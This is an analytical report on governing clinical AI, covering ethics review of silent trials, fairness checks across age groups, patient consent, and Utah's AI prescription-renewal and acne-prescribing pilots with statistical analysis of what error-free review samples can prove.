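India comes closer with the *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare*, which the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) issued in 2023. The guidelines set out an ethics review process and are intended for ethics committees, developers and doctors. But the ICMR is a research council, not a medical society, and it wrote the guidelines for people involved in research on AI. They do not specify what should happen when a hospital simply buys a finished product.

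### Why a research ethics committee may never see a system

American federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. These rules apply to federally funded studies, and many institutions follow them for other studies too. Quality improvement means changing a hospital's routines to improve its own care, and it generally needs no approval from a research ethics committee unless it is also research.

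A university team that wants to publish a study testing an AI program on 10,000 old X-rays must consult an ethics committee, even though the patients left the hospital long ago. A hospital that starts using the same program on every emergency patient may not have to, because it only wants to improve its own service. The FDA has separate rules for studies that test a device on people, but a hospital that uses a cleared product as labelled is not conducting such a study.

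The distinction between research and quality improvement can be hard to draw. The MetroHealth researchers called their randomised test of sepsis alerts a quality improvement initiative. Random assignment is typical of research, but the alerts were also part of an effort to improve the hospital's own care.

Exempting quality improvement from ethical review makes sense because hospitals constantly change their checklists, staffing and order forms, and a committee that had to approve every change would prevent many useful ones. This reasoning applies poorly to clinical AI when nobody yet knows whether the program will improve care at the hospital using it. Brazil's resolution partly accounts for this by requiring AI pilot projects to follow the ethical principles of research and by giving patients the right to refuse experimental interventions.

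### From a silent trial to live use

In a silent trial, a program runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. Researchers tested Epic's second sepsis model this way at Mass General Brigham.

Suppose a hospital wants to introduce a program that flags collapsed lungs. It takes 100 chest X-rays a day, tests the program on old images, and then runs it silently for 100 days. Next, it shows doctors the flags in alternate weeks, and finally it turns them on permanently. Under American rules, the review depends largely on the purpose of the project:

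| Stage | Do doctors see the flags? | Reviewer if the project is research | Reviewer if it is quality improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old X-rays | No | Research ethics committee, often under a simplified procedure | Hospital's AI committee, if there is one |
| Silent trial | No | Research ethics committee, which can often waive consent | Hospital's AI committee, if there is one |
| Live use in alternate weeks | Yes | Research ethics committee, which decides whether patients must consent | Hospital's AI committee, if there is one |
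| Permanent use | Yes | None, once the study is over | Hospital's AI committee, if there is one |

A silent trial carries little risk, but researchers face a difficult question about when to check the results. Suppose that on day 30 of a 100-day trial, the program flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray that the radiologist read as normal, and the patient has gone home. If the researchers look at the results only at the end, they will discover the missed collapsed lung 70 days too late. If they check the flags every day, they can call the patient back, but the trial then affects care and is no longer entirely silent.

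The hospital should settle this before the study starts. If 2% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the program catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will produce about 12 flags a day. A radiologist outside the project could compare the flags with the original reports within a day and recall any patient who needs treatment. That is a manageable amount of work, and the research team could still keep the program's output from the doctors treating the patients.

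A silent trial can reveal a program's errors but not whether those errors will mislead doctors, as the biased model's did in the Michigan experiment. The first weeks of live use therefore need the closest review. But if the hospital classes the project as quality improvement, nobody from outside has to review those weeks. A better rule would base the review on whether the program can change a patient's care, regardless of whether the hospital plans to publish.

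### Fairness across patient groups

The silent trial also gives the hospital enough data for an ethical check. After 100 days it has 10,000 X-rays with the program's output and the radiologists' diagnoses, and it compares patients under 80 with older ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Under 80 | 80 or older | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Collapsed lungs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
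| Collapsed lungs caught | 144 | 26 | 170 |
| False flags | 784 | 118 | 902 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 93.4% | 90.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 65% | 85% |

Accuracy, the share of all X-rays that the program classifies correctly, is higher for the older patients, and the program's flags are slightly more likely to be right for them. But it misses more than a third of collapsed lungs in older patients, compared with a tenth in younger patients.

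This happens because the program gives older patients lower scores, so it flags fewer of them, whether or not they have a collapsed lung. Only 2% of the X-rays show one, so having fewer false flags raises accuracy more than the extra missed cases lower it. A vendor could truthfully advertise 91% accuracy overall and higher accuracy in older patients.

The older group includes only 40 collapsed lungs, so the sensitivity estimate for that group is uncertain (95% confidence interval, 50% to 78%). Even so, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 trials. A hospital too small to collect this many cases can ask the vendor for results by patient group, which the Joint Commission's guidance recommends, according to a summary by Palmieri and colleagues.

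One remedy is to lower the threshold for older patients. If the program distinguishes sick from healthy equally well in both groups, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of healthy older patients would catch 36 of the 40 collapsed lungs. The hospital would find ten more cases but also raise 78 more false flags, which is probably worthwhile when a false flag means only another look at the image. If old scars and thin bones make the program less accurate for older patients, a lower threshold will produce many more false flags, and the developer will have to retrain the model. A separate threshold for an ethnic group would also raise legal questions and depend on how accurately the hospital records ethnicity.

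The hospital could instead turn the program off for older patients, but those patients would lose any benefit from the 26 correct flags. The ACP warns against withholding AI from particular groups, because this can start a feedback loop that makes a model worse for them. It also warns against assuming that every model is biased.

According to epocrates, the ACP believes that validated measures of fairness have yet to be developed. Hospitals already have formulas for measuring fairness, but they have to decide which figures should be equal across groups. If a disease is more common in one group, a program with equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups will have a different positive predictive value in each. A committee therefore has to consider which kind of error would do more harm. For a program that detects collapsed lungs, sensitivity matters most because a missed case can kill.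 For a program that recommends surgery, false positives may be worse than missed cases.

### Telling patients and asking for consent

Societies broadly agree that patients should know about AI in their care but disagree about how much say patients should have. The CPME calls both awareness and consent an ethical requirement. The ACP leaves the details to the doctor's judgement but recommends "erring on the side of disclosure", partly because nearly 60% of Americans worry that AI will worsen their relationships with clinicians. A doctor using an ambient scribe, a program that listens to the visit and drafts the note, might begin by telling the patient that it is running and what happens to the recording.

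The AMA's 2024 policy, which Gold reprints, is ambiguous about who should be told when AI affects decisions at the point of care. It calls for disclosure "to both physicians and/or patients", so a hospital could argue that telling the doctor is enough. The policy is clearer that patients who deal with AI directly, for example through a chatbot, should be told so at the start. Patients may also ask for an additional review by a licensed clinician.

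Brazil's resolution is inconsistent too. One article gives patients the right to know when AI provides "relevant" support in their care, but another requires doctors to communicate and explain any use of AI, which would cover even a program that schedules appointments.

The WMA accepts that patients cannot always understand the technology. In such cases, it allows "consent for governance", in which patients trust doctors, institutions and regulators to protect their interests. This is realistic for a sepsis alarm that checks every patient every 15 minutes, including those who are unconscious. But patients can reasonably give that trust only if somebody is governing the system, so consent for governance amounts to no consent if a hospital has no AI committee and has not tested the program.

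The WMA also says that patients should be able to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment "where feasible". If AI is too deeply built into the hospital's systems for that, their data must remain anonymous and untraceable. This would protect privacy but not give patients the human assessment they asked for. It is also hard to carry out, since a program cannot alert a doctor about a patient it cannot identify.

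Deepti Pandita, who co-wrote the ACP's 2024 policy on AI, said in I.M. Matters' *Moving forward with AI in health care* (2024) that she favours always telling patients when AI is used, but that doctors sometimes do not know because it is built into the record system. A hospital therefore needs an inventory of its AI programs before it can expect doctors to tell patients about them.

### Vague principles and slow committees

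One reply to the fair objection that nobody can audit "relationality" is to define the principle as behaviour that an examiner can observe. *AI-Mediated Relational Competence in Medical Education* proposes assessing how trainees preserve patients' trust and share decisions when AI influences care, for instance in practice consultations with actors.

A hospital could do something similar for each of the ACP's guideposts:

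| Guidepost | What an auditor could measure |
|---|---|
| Relationality | How many of 50 patients recorded by an ambient scribe say that someone told them about it |
| Self-governance | How often doctors overrule a program, and how often they are right to |
| Competence | How accurately doctors read a set of 30 X-rays without the program |

These measures capture only part of each principle. A receptionist who reads out a standard sentence could score perfectly on the first measure without improving any patient's relationship with the doctor. This weakness is tolerable in the ACP's paper, which is meant to guide a doctor's judgement, but more serious in the WMA's statement, which makes impact assessments a condition of clinical use. A hospital could meet that condition with a two-page memo. To be auditable, the requirement would need a named assessor, the patient groups to compare, a minimum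 number of cases and a limit on the acceptable gap between groups.

Others object that more review delays useful tools. If a program would help doctors find one additional collapsed lung a week, a silent trial of 100 days would delay diagnosis for about 14 patients. A committee should consider that delay, but the hospital does not know beforehand whether the program will help, as Epic's first sepsis model showed.

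Hospitals can also shorten the delay. The AI committee can review the plan for live use during the silent trial, and a program that only drafts appointment letters can skip the trial. The CPME has asked for a standard questionnaire for rights assessments, which would save each hospital from designing its own. Small hospitals could share a committee. American rules already require a single research ethics committee for most federally funded studies at several sites, and hospitals could use the same arrangement for programs they introduce as quality improvement.

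## AI that prescribes: the Utah pilots and the societies' response

Most clinical AI advises a doctor or nurse, who then decides. Utah is testing systems that could make the decision themselves. In January 2026, a system from Doctronic began renewing existing prescriptions, at first with a doctor approving each one. In October, a system from Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne. The state has published its terms for both pilots and some early results, so readers can compare the evidence a regulator accepted with what the medical societies demand.

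### How the state allows it

State and federal laws do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In 2024, Utah's legislature had created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax particular rules for one company for a limited time. To do this, the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescribing, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

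*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic while the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. Doctronic did not receive a medical licence for its AI. The agreement does not bind federal agencies. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, but the pilots can continue only while that remains its position.

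### Renewals by Doctronic's AI

A patient who wants a renewal answers the program's questions, including ones about side effects and allergies. The program verifies the prescription, checks for drug interactions and assesses whether the drug is still working. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, gives the price as $4.

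The program covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues the renewal, and a physician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI issues renewals, and physicians check a random sample.

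According to Dinsmore, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI acts alone, and about 10% of later ones. The state's letter says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase but does not give a figure.

Utah has since added other companies. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists four pilots by 9 October 2026, including one from Legion for psychiatric drugs and one from August AI. To pass the Utah Department of Commerce's tests, Legion's AI must have physicians' agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. These limits are strict, but a program with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass the first test about one time in eight.

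### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's task is harder in one respect. A doctor has already made the diagnosis behind a renewal, but Nolla's AI has to decide for itself whether the patient has acne. Its choice of treatment is much narrower, since it can prescribe only from a short list of treatments for the skin's surface. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of oversight:

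| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from launch. It forbids Nolla to sell patients' data or suggest that Utah endorses the product. Nolla may share de-identified patient data with outside auditors whom the office has vetted. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

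### What 100 or 500 error-free cases can prove

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 100 patients and find no serious errors. That does not mean the AI never makes one. If it made a serious error in 3% of patients, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A true rate of 3% is therefore just compatible with a clean record, by the usual 95% standard. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. For a true error rate *p* and *n* patients, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

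Highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ *n*

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors that rate would cause in 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits, or even zero, but the reviews cannot show that. One serious error in 500 patients would raise the highest plausible rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

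The formula also assumes that the reviewing physician catches every error, which is doubtful given how often doctors accepted wrong AI advice in experiments. If Nolla's reviewers missed 30% of serious errors, the limit would be 4.3% after 100 cases in which they found none, and nearly 0.9% after 500. Reviewers could reduce this problem by choosing a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

Reviewers also cannot detect some errors at the time of review. A prescription for acne can look sensible then and turn out to be wrong a month later, when the rash has not cleared because it was never acne. The company has to contact patients again to find such errors. Results from the 500 patients also apply only to similar patients and to the version of the software that treated them.

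Once physicians check only a sample, evidence accumulates more slowly. Assuming 20 patients a week, Nolla would need 25 weeks to add another 500 cases. A sample can also miss regular errors. If Doctronic's AI renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, it would make two serious errors a month, but a 10% sample would include one only about every five months.

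### Why the drug matters

An error rate of up to 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams because most mistakes are mild and the patient can see them. The wrong cream typically causes dry or irritated skin, which improves when the patient stops using it. Some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, so the program still has to check for pregnancy.

The same rate would be far too high for isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Five hundred cases without a serious error would not rule out 60 such errors in 10,000 patients. Nolla's pilot is therefore fairly safe more because of its short list of drugs than because of its 500 reviews. If the company later asks to add stronger drugs, its record with creams should count for little.

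Doctronic's list includes riskier drugs, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause fatal bleeding. A patient who should have stopped taking one may feel well until the bleeding starts. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals in this class and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. They would have to review 30,000 and find none to lower that limit to one in 10,000.

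The state acknowledged this difference in May 2026, four months after the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding safeguards for several others. Under the proposal, the program should ask patients taking the two blood thinners and a related drug about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations before every refill, and send the case to a physician if any answer is yes. Patients should also see a physician at about 90 days, and the company should have current laboratory results on file before it releases the drug.

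In the memorandum, officials decided against making Doctronic obtain each patient's full medical record, partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later they undermined this reason by asking for laboratory results for the blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, so the missing records matter for at least those drugs.

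### The first results

Utah has released results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with its recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Agreement rose to 97% after a secondary review, according to Yesil (2026) in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

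Before the launch, Doctronic had given the state a more impressive figure. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the AI's treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, and that this helped persuade officials to proceed. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, and the 99.2% figure was weak evidence about renewals.

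A high rate of agreement with doctors can hide serious errors, as it can with X-ray programs in the ACR's registry. If doctors approve 80% of requests, a program that approved every request would agree with them 80% of the time without checking anything.

The direction of the disagreements matters even more. In 1,000 requests, 91% agreement leaves 90 disagreements. If the AI refused 80 renewals that a doctor would have granted, the main harm is delay. If it granted 80 that a doctor would have refused, some patients could come to serious harm, even though the agreement rate is the same. The State of Utah told its medical board that the system generally errs on the side of caution and that the disagreements mostly carried mild risk, which is reassuring if the independent review confirms it.

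The rise to 97% proves little. The state says reviewers re-examine cases in which the AI and the physician disagreed. If this is the secondary review Yesil describes, it could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody re-examined the cases in which the two agreed but may both have been wrong.

The state also reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This counts in the AI's favour, since some disagreements are differences of opinion between competent doctors. But it casts doubt on Legion's pass marks. If psychiatrists disagree on 5% of renewals, an excellent program could fail to reach 98%, and a mediocre one could pass if its reviewers were lenient.

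About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, but officials judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Physicians were still approving every renewal at that stage, so the lack of incidents is better evidence of how well the AI and doctors work together than of how well the AI works alone.

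### The case for the pilots

The state argues mainly that the pilots will improve access to care. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate in the May memorandum, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A program can renew a prescription in minutes, at night, in several languages and for a few dollars. The state hopes this will help people in rural areas and people who are between doctors.

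Running out of a drug can be dangerous too. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year are associated with Americans not taking their medicines as prescribed. The pilots could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. A fair assessment of the pilots has to count the harm from missed renewals as well as from wrong ones.

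Officials also point out that ordinary renewals involve less care than people may assume. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a series of requests after a brief look at each. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can dispense an emergency refill based only on the record of past purchases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, argues that within narrow limits the AI can be more thorough than a rushed visit.

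The comparison with pharmacists is imperfect, as the officials say. A pharmacist sees the patient and may have known them for years. An emergency refill in Utah is also limited to a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. Doctronic's patients have chronic diseases, for which a doctor learns most from changes in blood pressure or kidney function over time, and a record of purchases does not show those changes.

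The third argument is that supervised use produces knowledge that states need to write good laws. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* presents the pilot as a way to obtain real-world results. The state has already learned from it. Doctronic had advertised malpractice insurance for its AI, but in May officials noticed that its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. They asked the company to remove the clause. The October contract with Nolla bans such disclaimers from the start.

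But officials could have found that clause by reading the terms before the launch. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, who raised the concerns about blood thinners and flecainide, could also have done so earlier if the state had asked them. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of the benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

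### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement with Doctronic only after the system was in use. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately. They wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated or ineffective treatment for months or years.

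The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the company reported monthly and that they could cancel the pilot at any time. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. Their reply was a good answer for the first phase, but the board objected mainly to what comes after it. The consumer group Public Citizen also argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous as the AI gains independence.

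At the AMA's June meeting, several speakers criticised the Utah pilot. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, said that refills for conditions such as diabetes and depression "are not merely administrative transactions", according to Awesome Capital's *ama adopts policy pushing back on ai* (2026), which reposts a MedPage Today report. She also named controlled substances, which Doctronic's AI is not allowed to renew. She wanted more study before the AMA passed a resolution, and said her academy supports AI where physicians can verify the output.

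After the meeting, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, argued in a Salt Lake Tribune article quoted by Henry that physicians must be able to trust that a technology has been rigorously evaluated before it enters patient care. Utah is doing part of the evaluation during patient care. This difference matters less in the first phase, when a physician approves every decision, much as in a supervised trial, than in later use, when the AI acts without waiting for a physician's approval.

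### What the AMA's June 2026 policy requires

The policy that the House of Delegates adopted in June sets conditions for AI that prescribes, not the ban that Roxanne Tyroch sought in the resolution the AMA (2026) had circulated. It grew out of a proposal by Texas doctors, according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing and managing care. The AMA will lobby for laws under which such a tool must:

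- work as part of a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician
- respect continuity of care, for instance when a patient moves from one doctor to another
- have transparent, auditable data that demonstrate its safety and efficacy
- be subject to appropriate regulation, including on liability and documentation
- comply with the AMA's general policy on AI

Of the five requirements, only the one for auditable data directly requires evidence about performance. It does not specify how many cases are needed, which errors count as serious or who should do the auditing. Doctronic could argue that its monthly reports to the state already satisfy it. At the same meeting, delegates set a fixed audit schedule for insurers' AI tools but not for tools that prescribe.

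The requirement for a treating physician's direction is much harder to meet. In the last phase of the Utah pilots, the AI acts and physicians check a sample of its decisions, so no treating physician directs each one. Many of the patients the state most wants to reach have no regular doctor. The AMA's condition would rule out the service for them, however safe it proved to be, unless a physician working for the company counts as the treating physician, which the policy does not specify.

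### The autumn documents

Between August and November 2026, the AMA published a series of documents on professional roles in the age of AI. The first was *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine: An Enduring Scope of Practice* (2026). Scope of practice means the tasks a profession's licence allows, which doctors have long disputed with nurses and pharmacists. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA insists in this framework that doctors remain central to patient care.

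#### The joint statement

On 1 October, four days before Nolla announced its pilot, the ACP published a joint statement on the role of augmented intelligence. Its six signatories were the AMA, the ACP, the American College of Surgeons, the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. Together they represent most of the doctors whom patients see first, so their position should matter to lawmakers.

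None of the six signatories can approve a prescribing program or take one out of use, and they have stressed different kinds of evidence. The family physicians want a doctor to be able to verify the output, which means checking individual cases. Doctronic's first phase would largely satisfy them, but its third would not. In its June policy, the AMA asks for data on the tool as a whole, and the ACP's ethics paper emphasises governance by the institutions that use AI.

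#### Agentic AI

In mid-October the AMA published a framework on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as reading a record, choosing a drug and sending the prescription. Its central idea is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). Industry groups have been writing such guidance because federal regulation is lacking (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). Until that changes, the hospital or state that adopts an agent has to judge the evidence.

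The principle is close to Utah's, since the state also gives the AI more independence as its record grows. The remaining disagreement should be about how much evidence to require at each step, which the rule of three can help settle. For example, a state could require physicians to review thousands of an AI agent's blood thinner renewals before they stop checking each one.

#### Liability

On 29 October the AMA followed with a framework on who should bear responsibility when clinical AI fails. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as a more detailed breakdown of the AMA's earlier guidance. The AMA says clear accountability helps protect patients and support responsible innovation.

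Liability makes a company pay if a court finds it at fault, but unlike a testing requirement, it does not make the company prove anything before launch. It still gives the company a reason to test well, particularly if an insurer bases the premium on the results. It is less useful against rare harms, because a patient who bleeds after a wrong renewal may never learn that the AI caused it. Utah and the AMA hold fairly similar positions on liability, since the state's contract with Nolla preserves patients' right to sue and the AMA already wanted developers of autonomous systems to accept liability.

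#### FDA oversight of generative AI

The AMA has also called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, which it says would protect patients while supporting innovation in medical devices. The FDA is the body best equipped to do this because it can demand studies, inspect a company's data and order changes in every state at once. Under a risk-based approach, a program that prescribes acne cream would need less evidence than one that renews blood thinners.

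The FDA has shown little interest in regulating the Utah pilots. Unless it regulates them, the evidence required will vary by state, and a company can launch wherever the requirements are lowest.

#### Licensure

In June, AMA delegates ordered a study of how states might regulate and license autonomous AI. In November, the AMA announced a new policy in an article titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The AMA says the policy draws a clear line between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine.

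State legislatures and medical boards would have to enforce this line. It is based on what the applicant is, so evidence of how well the software performs would not change it. It would not stop the Utah pilots, because the state agreed not to enforce certain laws and never licensed an AI. A licence matters less to patients than whether somebody has tested the software, can switch it off and will compensate them for its mistakes.

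### Patients or the profession

Doctors earn money from visits that a $4 renewal could replace, so it is reasonable to ask whom these demands protect. The companies and the state have interests of their own, and an interested party can still be right. A more useful test is whether a demand would fall away if good evidence showed that an AI was as safe as a doctor at a particular task:

| Demand | Could good evidence satisfy it? | Whom it mainly protects |
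|---|---|---|
| Auditable data on safety and efficacy | Yes | Patients |
| Continuity of care | Yes, if the patient's doctor receives a record and patients get the check-ups they need | Patients |
| Clear liability | No, because even a safe program sometimes fails | Patients, and doctors who might otherwise take the blame |
| Direction by the treating physician | No | Both |
| No physician's licence for AI | No | Mainly the profession |

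The demand for a treating physician is the hardest to classify. A doctor who sees a patient about blood pressure tablets may notice a suspicious mole or signs of depression, which a program that handles only renewals would miss. Patients would lose this wider check if cheap renewals replaced their visits. Public Citizen shares the concern about declining human review, which suggests that the concern is more than professional self-interest.

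However, a doctor's involvement protects patients only if the doctor has the time and information to catch mistakes. A physician who approves hundreds of AI renewals a day may do little more than sign them. If the AMA wants physicians to direct these tools for safety, it should say how much time physicians need per case and test how many errors they catch, for instance by inserting known mistakes among the renewals they review.

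Researchers should also be able to measure whether patients without a regular doctor are better off with the AI. The Utah pilots cannot show this because they compare the AI's decisions with physicians' opinions. The state could randomly assign eligible patients to AI renewal or to the usual routes, then count emergency visits, hospital stays and missed doses. If 1% of patients normally suffer a serious drug-related problem within six months, researchers would need about 6,200 patients in each group, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 1.5%. That is far more than 500, but a popular service that costs a few dollars could recruit them.
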